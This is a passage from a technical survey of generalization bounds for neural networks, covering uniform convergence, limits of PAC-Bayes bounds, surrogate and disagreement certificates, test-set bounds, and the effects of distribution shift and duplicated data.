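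An ordinary loss avoids the slow rate because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of a single function, and estimating that average does not require the sample to fill the space. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in averages over all functions with a slope of at most 1. In $d$ dimensions, the number of these functions that differ from one another by more than $\epsilon$ grows exponentially in $(1/\epsilon)^d$.

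### A classifier that generalizes but has no useful uniform bound

Some looseness would remain even after a perfect analysis. Nagarajan and Kolter studied *uniform convergence* bounds, which hold for every model in a set on the same good samples. Their main example is a linear classifier trained with one gradient step per training point. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its class and $D$ coordinates of Gaussian noise, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training points.

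The informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct class. The noise coordinates add about 32 on a training point, because the classifier was fit to that point's noise, but almost nothing on a new point. The score is therefore about 36 on training data and 4 on new data, and the classifier is correct on both.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training point changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole altered sample wrong. Because normal noise is symmetric, the altered sample is as likely as the original. Any set of good samples with probability at least 3/4 must therefore contain some training set together with its altered copy. This means a two-sided uniform bound has to allow for a model with a population loss near 0 and an empirical loss of 1. If the true gap is at most ε, the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε, even when it covers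 only the classifiers that this training method produces.

The altered sample makes the classifier look worse than it is, but a certificate only has to account for samples that make a model look better. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the theorem does not cover a truly one-sided uniform bound, but argue that existing techniques do not provide one. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, although one-sided in form, are nearly vacuous in the same example. Their result leaves open whether explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, would make uniform convergence bounds useful. They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

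Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply the bound to a simpler stand-in $Q$, known as a surrogate. The gap of the trained model $h$ then splits into three parts:

$$\text{gap}(h)=\text{gap}(Q)+\big[L(h)-L(Q)\big]+\big[\hat L(Q)-\hat L(h)\big].$$

In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a tight bound. They noted this, but objected that a bound for the simplified classifier does not explain why the original works. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only $\text{gap}(Q)$. For overparameterized linear regression, they use the fit to noise-free labels as the surrogate and bound the other two parts. $L(h)-L(Q)$ is the weak point because it involves population losses. A theorist can bound it under assumptions about the data distribution,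 but a developer has to measure it on new data.

### A learnable problem with an unlimited KL divergence

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail even in one dimension. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to $N$, and the label is −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any learner that returns a threshold consistent with its sample to reach an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large $N$ is. Yet for every learning algorithm and every number $M$, there is a data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence between posterior and prior exceeds $M$ or the error exceeds 25%. This holds for any prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. The learner has to place its threshold near its sample points, which can be anywhere in a huge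 domain, so its posterior changes too much from sample to sample for any single prior to be close to most of the posteriors.

The theorem requires many examples only when the domain is very large. The number of examples it requires for a PAC-Bayes analysis grows like the iterated logarithm of the domain size $N$, which is the number of times one must take a logarithm to get from $N$ down to 1. For $N=2^{65{,}536}$, the base-2 iterated logarithm is only 5.

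The hard distribution also depends on the algorithm. If the distribution of inputs is known in advance, 20 thresholds can be spaced evenly in probability so that every possible threshold differs from one of them on at most 2.5% of inputs. The KL divergence from a uniform prior over these 20 is at most ln 20 ≈ 3 nats. The theorem also doesn't apply to a prior learned from part of the sample, since it covers only priors that do not depend on the sample. The review summary that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper includes the objection that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist than the one the paper used. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's bound can also fail.

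The usual PAC-Bayes analysis of gradient descent adds normal noise to the final weights. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) proves that this analysis fails on a class of problems with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, even when the prior is the average posterior over all samples. It is still unknown whether another prior would give a better high-probability bound.

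### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds that depend only on the training set and the returned model. Suppose there are $d$ possible inputs, any labelling of them is possible, and a model $h$ perfectly fits a sample of $n=d/2$ of them. If the developer fixed $h$ in advance and it is the true labelling, its population loss is 0. If training instead picked $h$ at random from all the models that fit, its guesses on the unseen half are wrong about half of the time, so its loss is about 1/4. The training set and the model are the same in both cases, so the bound gives the same number, which must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

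A bound that also depends on the algorithm can only partly avoid this. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some family of problems well, its loss on some other problems is hard to estimate from its training data. In an example with 11 labels, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of overparameterization may not fit practical cases, and that a developer may not care whether a bound is tight everywhere when it is easy to compute for the network at hand. The second objection is convincing when the bound is used as a certificate, because a certified error rate of 2.8% is useful even if the same formula would give 100% for another network. It is less convincing when the bound is used as an explanation, because a theory of why networks generalize should identify the cases in which they don't.

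In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior provides the missing assumption about the problem, which has to come from somewhere other than the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate why with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that has the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Both $x$ and $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taken modulo 19, fit these values, but at the input 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, and a uniform prior over the right family gives either one the same divergence of 5.9 nats, so the bound cannot be used to choose between the families.

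Learning the prior from earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because the next problem might not resemble them. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring short programs, with length measured relative to information the learner already has. The file-length priors used in the language-model certificates are a crude, computable version of this idea. Ebtekar and colleagues still consider it unclear whether existing bounds explain the behaviour of practical networks, and cite results on both sides.

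### Certificates for the network as trained

Dziugaite and Roy's early guarantees, from 2017, covered networks with random noise in their weights. Recent work tries to prove guarantees for the trained network without changing it.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the true error of 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million weights, all trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and adds a margin to the training error. With the best division, the reported bounds are between 30% and 46%, compared with test errors of 12% to 30%.

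These bounds are not valid for trained networks. The margin depends on how the images fall into the regions, not on the network, and with the simplest division into regions it is 36.7 percentage points for all 30 networks. A network that memorized its training images and mislabelled every other image would have a training error of 0 and a claimed bound of 36.7%, but a true error of 100%. The proof appears to go wrong where it conditions on the trained model but still treats the training images as a fresh sample. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training loss for the same reason.

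*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead bounds a model's error using a simpler surrogate model. If two classifiers give an image the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates differ by at most the rate at which they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires fresh images but no labels. The developer bounds the surrogate's error, counts its disagreements with the original model on the fresh images, and adds an exact binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate to the surrogate's bound.

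The table shows their results at 99% confidence. The last row gives the exact binomial bound, calculated as if the developer had labelled the fresh images (10,800 for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10) and the network had made errors on them at its test rate.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the trained network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Certificate, compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
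| Certificate, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Certificate, surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Direct test of the trained network | about 0.7% | about 6.4% |

Bazinet and colleagues trained the best surrogate on a random subset of the data and tested it on the rest, so its own guarantee is a test-set bound. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also did most of their learning on data not used to compute the bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogates had KL divergences of only 4.7 and 1.6 nats from their priors.

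The method makes sense when labels are expensive. Generative models have no separate labels, and a held-out document or image is enough to compute the log-loss or the denoising loss, so a developer with fresh data can test a generative model directly. The disagreement bound is more useful for comparing a network with its compressed version. For two language models fine-tuned to classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee that rounding the weights to 4 bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

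### What a held-out test set does better

A test-set bound has no KL term, so 10,000 test points give a margin of 0.012 (with $B=1$) for a network of any size. The million-weight network whose weights each moved one standard deviation would need about 1.7 billion training points to get the same margin from a PAC-Bayes bound. But a test set doesn't reduce the loss range, and the Wasserstein distance between a perfect generator's output and a held-out sample is still large in high dimension.

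PAC-Bayes has the best chance when data are scarce, because setting data aside then hurts training. Suppose the choice is between holding out a fraction $f$ of the data and using all of it in a PAC-Bayes bound. Comparing the Hoeffding forms, the PAC-Bayes margin is smaller only if

$$\mathrm{KL}<\ln\frac1\delta\Big(\frac1f-1\Big).$$

With a third of the data held out and δ = 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 6 nats. At δ = 0.000001 it is 28. Few trained networks stay that close to a prior, although an optimized prompt might. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on small problems, after tuning the learning algorithm and the parameters of each bound. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a Chernoff-type test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound beat both. The paper raises the question of whether some PAC-Bayes bound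 could reduce to the exact binomial one when the posterior equals the prior.

A PAC-Bayes bound can also guide training, unlike a test-set bound. This advantage is small when we choose among a short list of finished models, because a union bound over 1,000 candidates raises the margin on 10,000 test points only from 0.012 to 0.022. The advantage is larger for a continuous search over weights and noise levels.

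The remaining reason to compute a PAC-Bayes bound is to explain generalization, which a test set cannot do. A bound can support an explanation if its terms rise and fall with the real gap. A bound that grows with more data while the test error falls therefore explains generalization poorly, whatever its value at one sample size.

### Shifted and duplicated data

Test-set and PAC-Bayes bounds both assume that the data are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. Suppose a test-set bound puts the loss at no more than 0.312, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a fifth of next year's inputs are of a kind that the test set didn't include. If the model fails completely on those inputs, its loss can reach 0.8 × 0.312 + 0.2 ≈ 0.45. A larger sample of the old data would tighten the bound, but neither that nor a smaller δ would make it more accurate for the new data.

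Duplicates also cause errors. If a collection of 50,000 images contains five copies of each of 10,000 images, the PAC-Bayes margin for 5,000 nats is 0.50, not 0.22. Copies shared between the training and test sets are worse, because they also lower the measured loss. If a model has a loss of 0 on images it has memorized and 0.40 on new ones, and a fifth of the 10,000 test images also appear in the training set, the test loss is 0.32 and the apparent certificate is 0.332, below the true loss of 0.40. The same leak affects a PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior if copies of the images used for the prior remain in the part used for the bound. Deduplicating before splitting the data removes only the copies the developer can recognize, and near-copies, such as a cropped photograph or a lightly edited article, are hard to find in a large collection.
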